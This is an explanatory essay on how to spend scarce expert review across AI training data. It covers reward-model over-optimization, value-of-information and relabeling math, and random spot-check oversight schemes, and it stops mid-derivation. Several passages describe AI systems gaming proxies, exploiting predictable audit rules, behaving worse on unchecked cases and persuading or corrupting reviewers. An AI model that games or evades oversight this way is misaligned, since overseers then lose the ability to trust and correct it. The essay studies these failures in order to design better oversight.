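# Allocating scarce expert oversight across training data

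## Why expert judgment is the scarce input

Developers improve large language models by having people or programs score the models' answers, then training the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. Almost anyone can score answers to everyday requests, but few people can judge a proof, a treatment plan or a change to security-critical software well. Each judgment can take these experts hours, while a model can produce thousands of such outputs a day. Allocating scarce expert oversight means deciding which outputs the experts should examine and how to apply their judgments to the outputs they don't have time to read.

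An *expert label* is a costly judgment of one output (a score, a choice, a verdict or a written critique) that developers treat as the standard. A *cheap label* is a less reliable judgment of the same thing, from a model, a crowd worker or a simple rule.

Software companies already have too few expert reviewers. Programmers propose changes to shared code as *pull requests*, which a colleague reads before the change goes in. Datadog, a software company, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*. If a thorough review takes an expert two hours, reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 500 engineers. A team of ten could thoroughly review 200 a week, or spend about two and a half minutes on every pull request.

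Companies under this pressure mostly end up reviewing a smaller share of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Merged changes were not reversed more often. That counts against a sudden collapse in quality, though the reversal rate would miss security holes that nobody has noticed.

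Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar squeeze across 718 firms. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, yet completed software tasks rose by at most 12% and possibly not at all, a shortfall that Chen and Stratton trace to code review. Anthropic, where the model Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026 by the count in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, calls review a bottleneck too, in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the launch notice for an automated reviewer. Automated review may not be enough. In a survey of 2,590 people at another large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using AI to review code and having less trouble keeping up. (The survey is correlational, and the most overloaded teams may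 be the ones that turn to AI review.)

The same arithmetic applies to training. The stakes per label are higher than in pull request review, where a verdict settles one change, because a verdict used in training can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### How judgments train a model

The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, receives prompts and writes outputs.
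2. People label a sample of the outputs, often by picking the better of two.
3. Developers train a second model to predict those labels. This *proxy reward model* can score any output almost for free.
4. The policy writes outputs in bulk, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely. This step repeats many times.

For pairwise choices, step 3 commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the proxy's score. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 73%.

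Training acts only on a proxy for the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the underlying premise that if the proxy is a good stand-in for the true reward, raising the average proxy reward should also raise the average true reward.

Having experts score everything, without a proxy, can take more time than human experts have. Ye and Benton (2026) did this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* to establish a performance ceiling for two tasks, writing short stories and planning alignment experiments. It took on the order of 100,000 expert grades, which was feasible because their "expert" was a stronger language model. At two hours a grade, a human expert would need about a hundred working years.

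### Over-optimization

A proxy trained on few labels scores some outputs too highly. The search in step 4 tends to find these outputs, and the policy drifts toward them. *Over-optimization* is the stage of training in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's score falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later declined.

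Their formulas use a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling: generate n outputs and keep the one that the proxy likes most. For that method the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

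R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at the start, and β sets how fast the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero gives a peak at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak's height and the amount of optimization possible before the true score starts to fall. More labels generally improved the gold scores and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies barely beat chance.

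The pattern persists in newer training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the reward came from written grading criteria. The true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. By step 600 the proxy score had climbed to 72%, but the policy was worse than at step 240. The proxy score can't reveal such a decline. Only fresh labels from the trusted judge can, so experts are needed throughout training as well as before it.

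Only some kinds of proxy error produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly and does no damage. Similarly, according to Gao and colleagues, if the proxy's errors were well-behaved random noise, independent of true quality, optimization would yield less than the proxy score indicated, but the true score would keep rising. Errors do harm when they favor some kind of bad output, because training then produces more of it. Expert time is therefore better spent finding these errors than confirming that a proxy overrates everything equally.

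### The 2016 definition of scalable oversight

The idea of a limited oversight budget is older than today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists *scalable oversight* as one of five research problems and describes it as ensuring safe behavior despite "limited access to the true objective function". In this problem, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least ask a human about a given case, but asking often takes too many resources. The system may therefore extrapolate badly from the few samples it gets.

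*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No one can do that for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal can do well by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper proposes evaluating the true objective a few times and an imperfect proxy many times, and it distinguishes labeling random episodes from labeling episodes the learner requests.

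The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for supervising AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task requires. That is a problem of difficulty, while the 2016 version is mainly one of cost. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses the term for both. Most later work addresses difficulty, for instance by having two models debate in front of a weaker judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That is a little too strong, since Ye and Benton had worked on this volume problem five months earlier, though their experiment included no human experts.

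### Oversight as a question of quantity

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that the more central case for oversight is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a human could understand after enough investigation, but which would take too much human time to investigate individually. He thought the field was wrong to emphasize an AI whose actions no human could understand, which is what people tend to picture. On this view, oversight techniques need to get the same quality of judgment for less human time.

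The *per-action oversight budget*, the amount of human labor available for each action, determines how subtle a problem reviewers can detect. Two and a half minutes on a pull request might be enough to notice a missing test, but is unlikely to be enough to notice that one branch of the code skips a permission check. Shlegeris concedes that for a sufficiently subtle action, having too little labor to judge it is equivalent to being unable to judge it at all. But no project would spend anything near its whole budget on one action. Shlegeris also expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that are not far beyond human ability. The entire project could probably catch a dangerous action by such a model, but the action could easily pass the review it would get in practice. The post offers no data for this forecast.

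To judge an action, a reviewer does not need to know the best possible solution. A reply under the post gives the example of an AI that submits a pull request. The reviewer has to rate how good the change is and determine whether it is harmful, for instance whether it adds a vulnerability.

An even split of the budget may also be a mistake. If larger models learn more from each label, it could be best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Shlegeris called for research on this tradeoff.

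Shlegeris describes two ways oversight can fall short. *Throughput* can be too low, so that the budget buys too few labels of the required quality, or *latency* can be too high, so that the labels arrive too late. Hiring more experts raises throughput but does not shorten a two-hour review. High latency leaves an agent idle while it waits for someone to approve a risky step. It also hurts training because the policy keeps changing before the label arrives, and an expert label that arrives a thousand steps late describes an earlier version of the model. When Ye and Benton trained against a weak proxy, over-optimization began within a few hundred steps.

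### The allocation problem

Suppose a model has produced N outputs. Output i has a true score Gᵢ, which an expert can determine at a cost of cᵢ hours. A cheaper judge scores every output at almost no cost and is wrong on some fraction e of them. The *labeling budget* is B expert hours. A plan gives each output a probability qᵢ of expert review, and on average it stays within budget if

Σ qᵢcᵢ ≤ B.

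With 10,000 pull requests, two hours for each review and 400 expert hours, the probabilities can average no more than 2%. What makes a plan good depends on what the labels are for:

- To train a better model, choose the reviews so that the policy ends up with the highest average true score after training on a proxy built from those labels.
- To measure a model, choose the reviews that give the smallest error in an estimate of the average true score, (1/N) Σ Gᵢ.
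- To catch dangerous outputs, maximize Σ qᵢpᵢhᵢ, where pᵢ is the estimated chance that output i is harmful and hᵢ is the damage it would do if no one stopped it. (This assumes that an expert who reviews a harmful output recognizes it.)

The error rate e is too coarse for any of these aims. Two judges might each err on 5% of changes, one at random and the other by always passing insecure code. The second is far more dangerous to train against.

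A small example shows how much the aims differ. A team has 1,000 code changes and enough expert time for 50 reviews. An automated judge (a language model that grades outputs) sorts the changes into groups, and the team has a rough idea from past experience of how many in each group are defective.

| Group | Changes | Share defective | Reviews to train | Reviews to measure | Reviews to catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
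| Judge is confident the change is fine | 900 | 2% | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Judge is undecided, ordinary code | 80 | 50% | 50 | 12 | 30 |
| Judge is suspicious, login code | 20 | 10%, all of them security holes | 0 | 2 | 20 |

When the goal is to catch defects, the login code comes first. Reviewing all 20 login changes finds both expected security holes, while 50 random reviews would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. But a 50-review sample chosen this way can't be used uncorrected to estimate the overall defect rate. It would turn up about 17 defects, or 34%, when the true rate across all the changes is 6%.

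For measurement, the best split gives each group a share of the reviews proportional to its size times the spread of its outcomes. Most reviews then go to changes that are almost certainly fine. After weighting each group by its size, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 50 reviews drawn at random from all the changes.

Of the three columns, training is the least certain. The undecided group is the natural choice because the cheap judge has the most to learn there. But when Ye and Benton picked the outputs on which their proxy's grades varied most, the resulting proxy was no better than one built from a random pick.

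All three aims draw on the same budget, and training can get the smallest share. In one of Ye and Benton's methods, a written grading guide steers the proxy, and each guide used only ten expert-graded outputs. The story-writing run still took around 3,000 expert grades, because choosing between candidate guides required 800 graded outputs and each check for over-optimization required 100.

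## What one more label is worth

An expert's verdict on an output is useful only if it could change what someone does next. The *value of information* puts a number on this. It is the expected result of the best decision after seeing a label, minus the expected result of the best decision now. If a stands for the decision, y for the label and U for the result, then

value of a label = E[maxₐ E(U | a, y)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

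The outer average in the first term runs over the verdicts the expert might give, since nobody knows the verdict in advance. The label's value is never negative before subtracting the cost of the expert's time, because the decision maker can always ignore the label.

### Accepting or rejecting an output

Suppose a team gains 1 by accepting a correct output, loses 4 by accepting an incorrect one, and gets 0 by rejecting. If the output is correct with probability p, accepting it has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is positive only when p exceeds 0.8, so without a label the team should accept outputs above that threshold and reject those below it.

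With a perfect label, the team accepts the output exactly when it is right, for an expected result of p. The label is therefore worth

p − max(0, 5p − 4) = min(p, 4(1 − p)).

A label is worth 0.5 at p = 0.5, where the team knows least about the output. Its value rises to 0.7 at p = 0.7 and peaks at p = 0.8, then falls steeply to 0.04 at p = 0.99. So the most uncertain item is not necessarily the most valuable one to label. The value peaks at the break-even point between accepting and rejecting, which depends on the stakes. If the loss from accepting a wrong output were 99 instead of 4, the break-even point would move to p = 0.99, and a label on an output that is almost certainly fine would be worth 0.99 instead of 0.04.

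Some outputs take longer to judge than others, so they should be compared by value per expert hour. An output at p = 0.7 that takes two hours to check is worth 0.7, or 0.35 an hour. One at p = 0.95 is worth only 0.2, but if an expert can check it in fifteen minutes, it yields 0.8 an hour and should come first.

Labels are rarely perfect. At p = 0.7, a label that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.51, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.13. A label that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favorable one raises the probability that the output is right only to 0.78. That is below the 0.8 needed to accept the output, so the team rejects it either way.

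These figures include only a label's value for the decision about the labeled output. A label used in training also changes how the proxy scores unlabeled outputs. The definition still applies, but calculating this part of the value requires predicting how the retrained model will behave.

### Choosing labels in sequence

Labels usually arrive one at a time, and each one can inform the choice of the next. This makes labeling a kind of *bandit problem*, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs and learns about an option by choosing it. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014) worked out the case where crowd workers sort items into two classes. The only payoff is the number of items in the right class when the budget runs out.

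In their basic model, each item has an unknown number θ, the share of careful workers who would call it positive, and the right answer is whatever the majority would say. If the question is whether a photo shows an adult, θ is close to 1 for photos of most people over 25 and close to 0.5 for a photo of someone just under 18. The person buying the labels starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely and updates after each label.

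Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with three items and money for one more label. The first item has two positive votes, the second has one positive and one negative, and the third has one positive. The expected gains in accuracy from labeling each item once more are 0, 3/16 and 0. For the second item, either vote would break the tie and raise the chance of a correct answer from 1/2 to 11/16. For the third item, the chance of a correct answer is 3/4. Another positive vote, which has probability 2/3, would raise it to 7/8, and a negative vote would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel because neither vote would change the answer.

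The *knowledge gradient* rule always chooses the label with the largest expected gain. It looks only one step ahead, so it is optimal when one label remains but can fail badly with a larger budget. Any item whose votes aren't tied has an expected gain of exactly zero, so once every tied item has received a label, all the expected gains are zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if the rule then defaults to the first item on the list, it keeps labeling that item forever. Choosing at random among the items with zero expected gain avoids this problem, but is often little better than random labeling.

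The accept-or-reject example has the same problem. At p = 0.7, one label with 60% accuracy is worth nothing, but two such labels are worth 0.06, because two favorable verdicts raise the probability that the output is right to 0.84, which is high enough for the team to accept it. A team that considered only the value of the next label would never request the first one.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, the *optimistic knowledge gradient*, scores an item by the better of the two possible outcomes instead of their average. In the three-item example, the scores become 1/16, 3/16 and 1/8. The second item still comes first, but the others no longer score zero. Every score stays above zero and shrinks as votes accumulate, so the rule keeps returning to every item, and with an unlimited budget every answer becomes correct. Chen and colleagues consider this the minimum requirement for a good rule. Their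 experiments are better evidence, because the optimistic rule produced more accurate labels than existing rules at the same budget on simulated and real data. It also takes little computation, whereas the computation needed to find the optimal sequence grows exponentially with the budget.

The optimistic rule also temporarily sets aside very ambiguous items. An item whose eight votes have split four to four scores 0.123, just below the 0.125 of an item with a single vote. When the budget is small and every item counts equally, it is better to set a few very ambiguous items aside and settle the easier ones. If an ambiguous item is a possible security hole, its stakes may justify many more votes.

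Looking one step ahead can also mislead because labels overlap. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to choose each question and the biomedical expert who answers it, when experts charge different fees. Two questions about the same kind of cell particle in two diseases might each look valuable, yet an answer to one can make the other nearly redundant. The system's reward for a set of questions is therefore the model's improvement multiplied by a measure of how different the questions are, divided by the total fee.

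Extra labels sometimes do harm. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies estimates of a new decision rule's performance that combine records of an old rule with annotators' guesses about what would have happened. It derives four patterns for how the estimate's error changes with more annotations of the same case. In one, the error is lowest at some finite number of annotations. In another, the first annotations make the estimate worse and only a large batch can improve it, provided that the annotators' bias is small enough. Labels can do harm here because a fixed formula averages in misleading ones that an ideal decision maker would ignore.

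### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule, which follows from the value of information, is to stop when no remaining label is worth its cost. In the accept-or-reject example, a perfect label that costs 0.1 is worth buying only for outputs with p between 0.1 and 0.975. With weak labels, this rule can stop too soon for the reason just given, so it is safer to compare the value of a small batch of labels with its cost.

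Many labeling projects use a confidence threshold instead. They keep buying labels for an item until the estimated probability of its leading answer is high enough. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested such a rule with ten simulated labelers, a budget of 15,000 labels and thresholds from 0.85 to 0.99. Because easy items needed fewer labels, the rule labeled roughly 23% to 50% more data within the same budget, depending on the setting. However, a single threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Stopping at 0.95 confidence is reasonable for a decision that breaks even at 0.8, but much too early for one that breaks even at 0.99.

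Majority voting can use fewer labels with no loss of accuracy. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) stop asking for votes as soon as the remaining ones can't change the result. If three votes are planned and the first two agree, the third is unnecessary. With labelers who are right 70% of the time, this takes an average of 2.42 votes per item instead of 3.

*Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to fine-tuning. For each question, the model has several candidate answers, each with an upper and lower confidence bound on its score. The method requests the correct answer only if the gap between the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound exceeds c/√(1 + q), where q is the number of labels requested so far and c sets how strict the test is. The threshold starts at c and falls to a tenth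 of that after 99 labels, and a fixed budget caps the total. One weakness is that the gap reflects differences in score as well as uncertainty. If one candidate is clearly excellent and another clearly terrible, the gap is wide, and the method may request a label even though the model has no doubt about the best answer.

### Labeling an item again or labeling a new one

If labelers make mistakes, a team can use its next label to check an old item or to label a new one. The value of checking depends on how much repeated votes improve accuracy. Suppose that each of three labelers is right with probability p and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), for a total of 3p² − 2p³. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time when each labeler is 70% accurate, and 97.2%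 of the time when each is 90% accurate.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for 2N + 1 votes, where i counts the wrong ones:

Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ C(2N + 1, i) p^(2N + 1 − i) (1 − p)^i.

| Accuracy of each labeler | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

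The first two extra votes help most when labelers are moderately good. They add 8.4 points of accuracy when each labeler is right 70% of the time, but only 2.5 points at 55%. All these figures assume that labelers make errors independently. Three automated judges with the same blind spot effectively provide one vote on the outputs it affects.

Extra labelers can also outvote an expert. In Sheng and colleagues' formula for three unequal labelers, the majority vote of people who are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time is right only 91% of the time, so the team would do better to use the expert's label alone. When the three are closer together, at 70%, 80% and 90%, the majority is barely more accurate than the best labeler.

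Sheng and colleagues then tested whether more accurate labels made up for having fewer items. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some of the labels at random to imitate careless workers, and trained decision trees on them. On a dataset of mushrooms, with 100 items and labels that were right 60% of the time, relabeling the old items improved the classifier more than adding new ones. With 50 items and labels that were right 80% of the time, adding new items improved it more. Extra items help most while the classifier is still learning quickly from each one, and cleaner labels help more once that learning has slowed.

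The cost of obtaining an item matters too. Sheng and colleagues compared five labels per item with one when an unlabeled item cost three times as much as a label. An item with five labels cost 8 units and an item with one cost 4, so the same money bought half as many items with five labels each. With labelers who were right 60% of the time, five labels still did better on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Another short model output usually costs almost nothing compared with a label, but long agent runs can be expensive to produce.

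Labeling every item equally often is wasteful, but relabeling the items whose votes disagree most turned out to be worse in the long run. If three workers with 60% accuracy all vote positive, there is still a 23% chance that the item is negative (if both classes are equally common), but a rule based on disagreement never revisits it. The same rule treats an item with 600 positive and 400 negative votes as disputed, although the answer is practically settled. Sheng and colleagues did better by estimating the probability that the majority was wrong and combining it with the uncertainty of a model trained on the data. Averaged over the datasets and the course of labeling, the classifiers reached 79.5% accuracy with this combination, compared with 73.7% when every item was labeled equally often.

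Lin and colleagues were more skeptical of relabeling. They also simulated workers with uniform accuracy, and identified three conditions that favor it:

- The classifier is flexible enough to fit mistakes in its training labels. With 500 labels at 75% accuracy, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers did better with repeated labels, while two simpler linear methods did better with one label per item.
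- The workers are moderately accurate. Very good workers leave little to correct, and very poor ones correct each other slowly.
- The budget is small. For decision trees and workers at 75%, single labels overtook repeated ones at around 60,000 labels. For workers at 55% the crossover came at around 4,000.

Relabeling helps more when the budget is small, which surprises people because they tend to think of it as something to do only with a large budget. Lin and colleagues explain the effect by the slope of the learning curves. A small noisy dataset misleads a flexible classifier, but with enough data the errors average out and the variety of new items matters more.

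Later work mostly refined this picture. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that relabeling became more important as they added noise to a set of handwritten digits. They proposed starting with few labels per item and increasing the number as training proceeds. *ActiveLab* (2023) scores labeled and unlabeled items on the same scale, so a team can compare relabeling an old item with labeling a new one. A labeled item ranks higher, for example, when a trained classifier disagrees with its label.

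It is uncertain how far these results carry over to proxy reward models. Reward models are very flexible and expert budgets are small, both of which favor relabeling. But reward models start from a pretrained language model that already contains a lot of information about the task, unlike the classifiers in these experiments. Expert labels should also contain less noise than crowd workers' labels, though they still contain some. Sheng and colleagues cite a survey in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses.

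### Raters per item in evaluation

A stronger result favors single labels when the aim is to compare models. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers on a budget of noisy labels is to label more items once each, rather than fewer items several times.

Only items on which the two classifiers disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose classifier A is right on 60% of these items, and a team can collect 300 labels from people who are right 70% of the time. With one label on each of 300 items, the labels agree with A 54% of the time on average, which is 4 points above chance, with a standard error of 2.9 points. With three labels on each of 100 items, the majority vote agrees with A 55.7% of the time on average, but the standard error rises to 5.0 points. A's lead over chance is therefore 1.4 standard errors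 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Majority voting makes the labels more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having fewer items.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured the diminishing return directly, on three datasets in which several people had labeled emotions in conversations. The task was to predict how a panel would vote after seeing some of its votes. On one dataset, the first additional vote cut the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.221. On the other two datasets, the second vote was also worth 30% to 40% as much as the first. In all 15 budget settings, spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

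In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They asked how to divide a budget of ratings between items and raters so that repeating a comparison of two models would give the same result. On every dataset they tested, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough for at least one metric, but the reliable design with the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the datasets covered toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures, and the usual practice is one to five raters per item.

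The two results concern different questions. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has a correct answer and that disagreement is error. For questions such as whether a joke is offensive, disagreement is part of what the evaluation should capture. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that most raters put in the same class, one by a much wider margin than the other. Both get the same majority label, so the difference in margin is lost. Consistent with this, Pandita and colleagues found that metrics sensitive to the full spread of responses benefited most from extra raters.

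Raters also have habits that persist from item to item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took these habits into account, the best number of raters for one metric rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. This matters for expert panels because they are small. If the same four doctors grade every answer and one is unusually harsh, grading more answers doesn't average out the harshness.

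In simulations of image labeling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement scores improved little beyond six to eight raters and dropped when the raters split into two sizable camps following different conventions. Experts who are split this way have to agree on a convention before more votes will help.

For an average score, ordinary sampling theory gives a rule of thumb. Let σ² be the variance of true quality between items and τ² the variance between independent ratings of the same item. With K ratings on each of N items, the variance of the estimated average is (σ² + τ²/K)/N. If an item costs C to produce and each rating costs L, the best number of ratings per item is

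K = √(Cτ² / Lσ²).

When outputs are nearly free, C is close to zero and one rating per item is best. If an agent run costs four times as much as a review, and experts differ from each other as much as the outputs differ in quality, two ratings per item is best.

### Direct labels or preferences

Experts can also say which of two answers is better without scoring either, which is cheaper. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a budget between true labels and these preferences to estimate some quantity, such as an average or the strength of a relationship, as precisely as possible. For each item, two AI models supply free guesses at the true label. A preference, which records which guess is closer to the truth, costs 1. The true label costs ρ, which is more than 1, and also reveals the preference.

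Their rule compares prices with information. Let e₃ be the part of the relevant variation that the free guesses already explain, e₂ the part explained once the preference is known, and e₁ the part explained by the true label. The best plan includes preferences whenever

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

If the guesses explain 20% of the variation, adding a preference raises this to 40%, and adding the true label raises it to 100%, then the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Preferences are then worth buying if a true label costs more than four times as much as a preference. They can't replace true labels entirely, because the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels goes to zero, as long as the true label carries information that the preference lacks. For example, two guesses may both be far too high, and a preference between them doesn't show by how much.

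Nobody knows e₁, e₂ and e₃ in advance, so the method first estimates them from a small batch of fully labeled items. It then gives every remaining item a probability of receiving a true label, a preference or nothing, and corrects the final estimate for those probabilities. With enough data, this estimate is at least as precise as one made by spending the whole budget on true labels for randomly chosen items, even if the models the method uses are poor.

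Dong and colleagues tested this on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with guesses from two language models. At cost ratios from 20 to 200, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. But they constructed the preferences from the human scores, so the preferences had none of the errors that real people would make when comparing two close guesses.

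The cost ratios may also be very different for expert work. Choosing between two politeness scores takes seconds. An expert who must check two long proofs to say which is better has already done most of the work of grading both, so a true label might cost only slightly more than a preference. In that case, the condition for buying preferences would hold only if a preference were nearly as informative as a label.

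## Random spot-checks as a training signal

A *spot-check* is an expert review of an output picked at random with a known probability. Unlike choosing labels by their expected value, spot-checking works even when no one can guess where the errors are. It can also serve as a training signal, because a model that can't predict which outputs an expert will read can't behave well on only those outputs.

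### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in a blog post, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. It had attracted research funding by 2016, when Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, listed a recommended grant of $50,000. The scheme works like this:

1. The system reaches a decision that calls for human feedback, such as whether to buy an asset.
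2. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
3. On heads, a human receives the relevant context and gives a verdict, which may arrive long after the decision.
4. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the human would say after heads, and acts on that prediction.
5. Any real verdict becomes training data for later predictions.

If one decision in 100,000 went to a human, a system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a human ten times a day. If each consultation took two hours, three people could supervise it. They could spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds because the system wouldn't have to wait for their answer.

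The drawback is that the system acts on predictions, which may be wrong. A weak predictor will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. If the predictor is very good, any remaining failure is either a rare prediction error or something the human would have allowed anyway.

Christiano gives two reasons why the check rate can't fall to zero. People who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs some real verdicts to learn from. A sophisticated predictor might need very few, because it can learn what people want from other evidence. For example, when someone asks movers to be careful with the boxes, that is evidence that they would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

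Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a more basic reason in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They consider training in which an automatic check rewards every correct output but also some incorrect ones. The check gives the same rewards whether all the outputs it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so the training logs are the same in both cases and no analysis of them can show which is true. Telling the two cases apart requires labels from a judge who knows something the check doesn't.

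### What the guarantee requires

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano applies the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers label a random subset of the system's own outputs and train on it continuously, choosing the subset only after the system has produced the outputs. Christiano claims a formal guarantee that the checked and unchecked cases can't noticeably differ. If the draw is independent of everything the system can observe, then

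P(output | checked) = P(output | unchecked),

so a system that behaves well on the checked cases must, on average, behave well on the others too. The usual workflow of labeling data first and deploying later offers no such assurance, because the deployed system may meet cases unlike its training data.

The equation fails if anything about a case reveals whether an expert will check it. If experts review outputs only on weekdays, a system that can see the date could behave badly at weekends. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure source of randomness. There is slight evidence that models exploit predictable rules. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small language model with audits triggered whenever two reward models' scores for an output differed by more than a fixed threshold. The number of outputs just below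 the threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

Even if spot-checks are perfectly random, the guarantee covers only average performance. Christiano's preferred formal version, in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, requires that for any sequence of cases, the system's total performance comes close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. Its main attraction is that it assumes nothing about where the cases come from. But Christiano imagines a predictor that is better than humans at some trivial detail. It gains a point each time it gets the detail right and loses one each time it makes a completely wrong prediction about something important, so it could match a human's total score while failing every decision that matters. Christiano considers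 this behavior very unnatural. One remedy is to require the predictor to do as well as a human who can consult and overrule it, though Christiano finds this unsatisfying.

In a later post, *low stakes alignment*, Christiano makes the restriction to averages part of the problem. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. Over T decisions, the goal is for the system to fall short of a well-behaved one by at most an amount of order

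ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is how many decisions go by before new labels can change the model. The average shortfall per decision is then of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. If a single decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the bound is useless. The bound is also proven only for a class of simple (convex) training problems that excludes neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

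Random spot-checking assumes that training never stops. Experts have to remain available for as long as the system runs, as Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* acknowledges, and they have to check more often if conditions change quickly. If a model needs 50 labels to learn to handle a new kind of case, and experts check 1% of cases, the model will process about 5,000 such cases before it has enough labels. Wei Dai, who restated the scheme in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), warns that a system might behave very badly while still adjusting.

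The reviewer must also be incorruptible. Random selection makes the checked cases representative, but it doesn't ensure that the verdicts are right. Dai recommends keeping the system's output away from whoever produces the label, so that it can't influence the label. That is possible when an expert writes an answer independently and a program compares it with the system's. But an expert who has to judge a proof must read it, and might be persuaded by a bad one. Dai initially thought that independent labels and a simple comparison would rule out tampering with the reward, but later had doubts. *Low stakes alignment* assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from humans.

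### Weighting a check by 1/p

A system trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output, including those that no expert reads. Suppose a cheap check gives an output the score a, an expert would give it c, and an expert reviews it with probability p. Let the reward be a without a review and a + (c − a)/p with one. The average reward over many coin flips is

(1 − p)a + p[a + (c − a)/p] = c.

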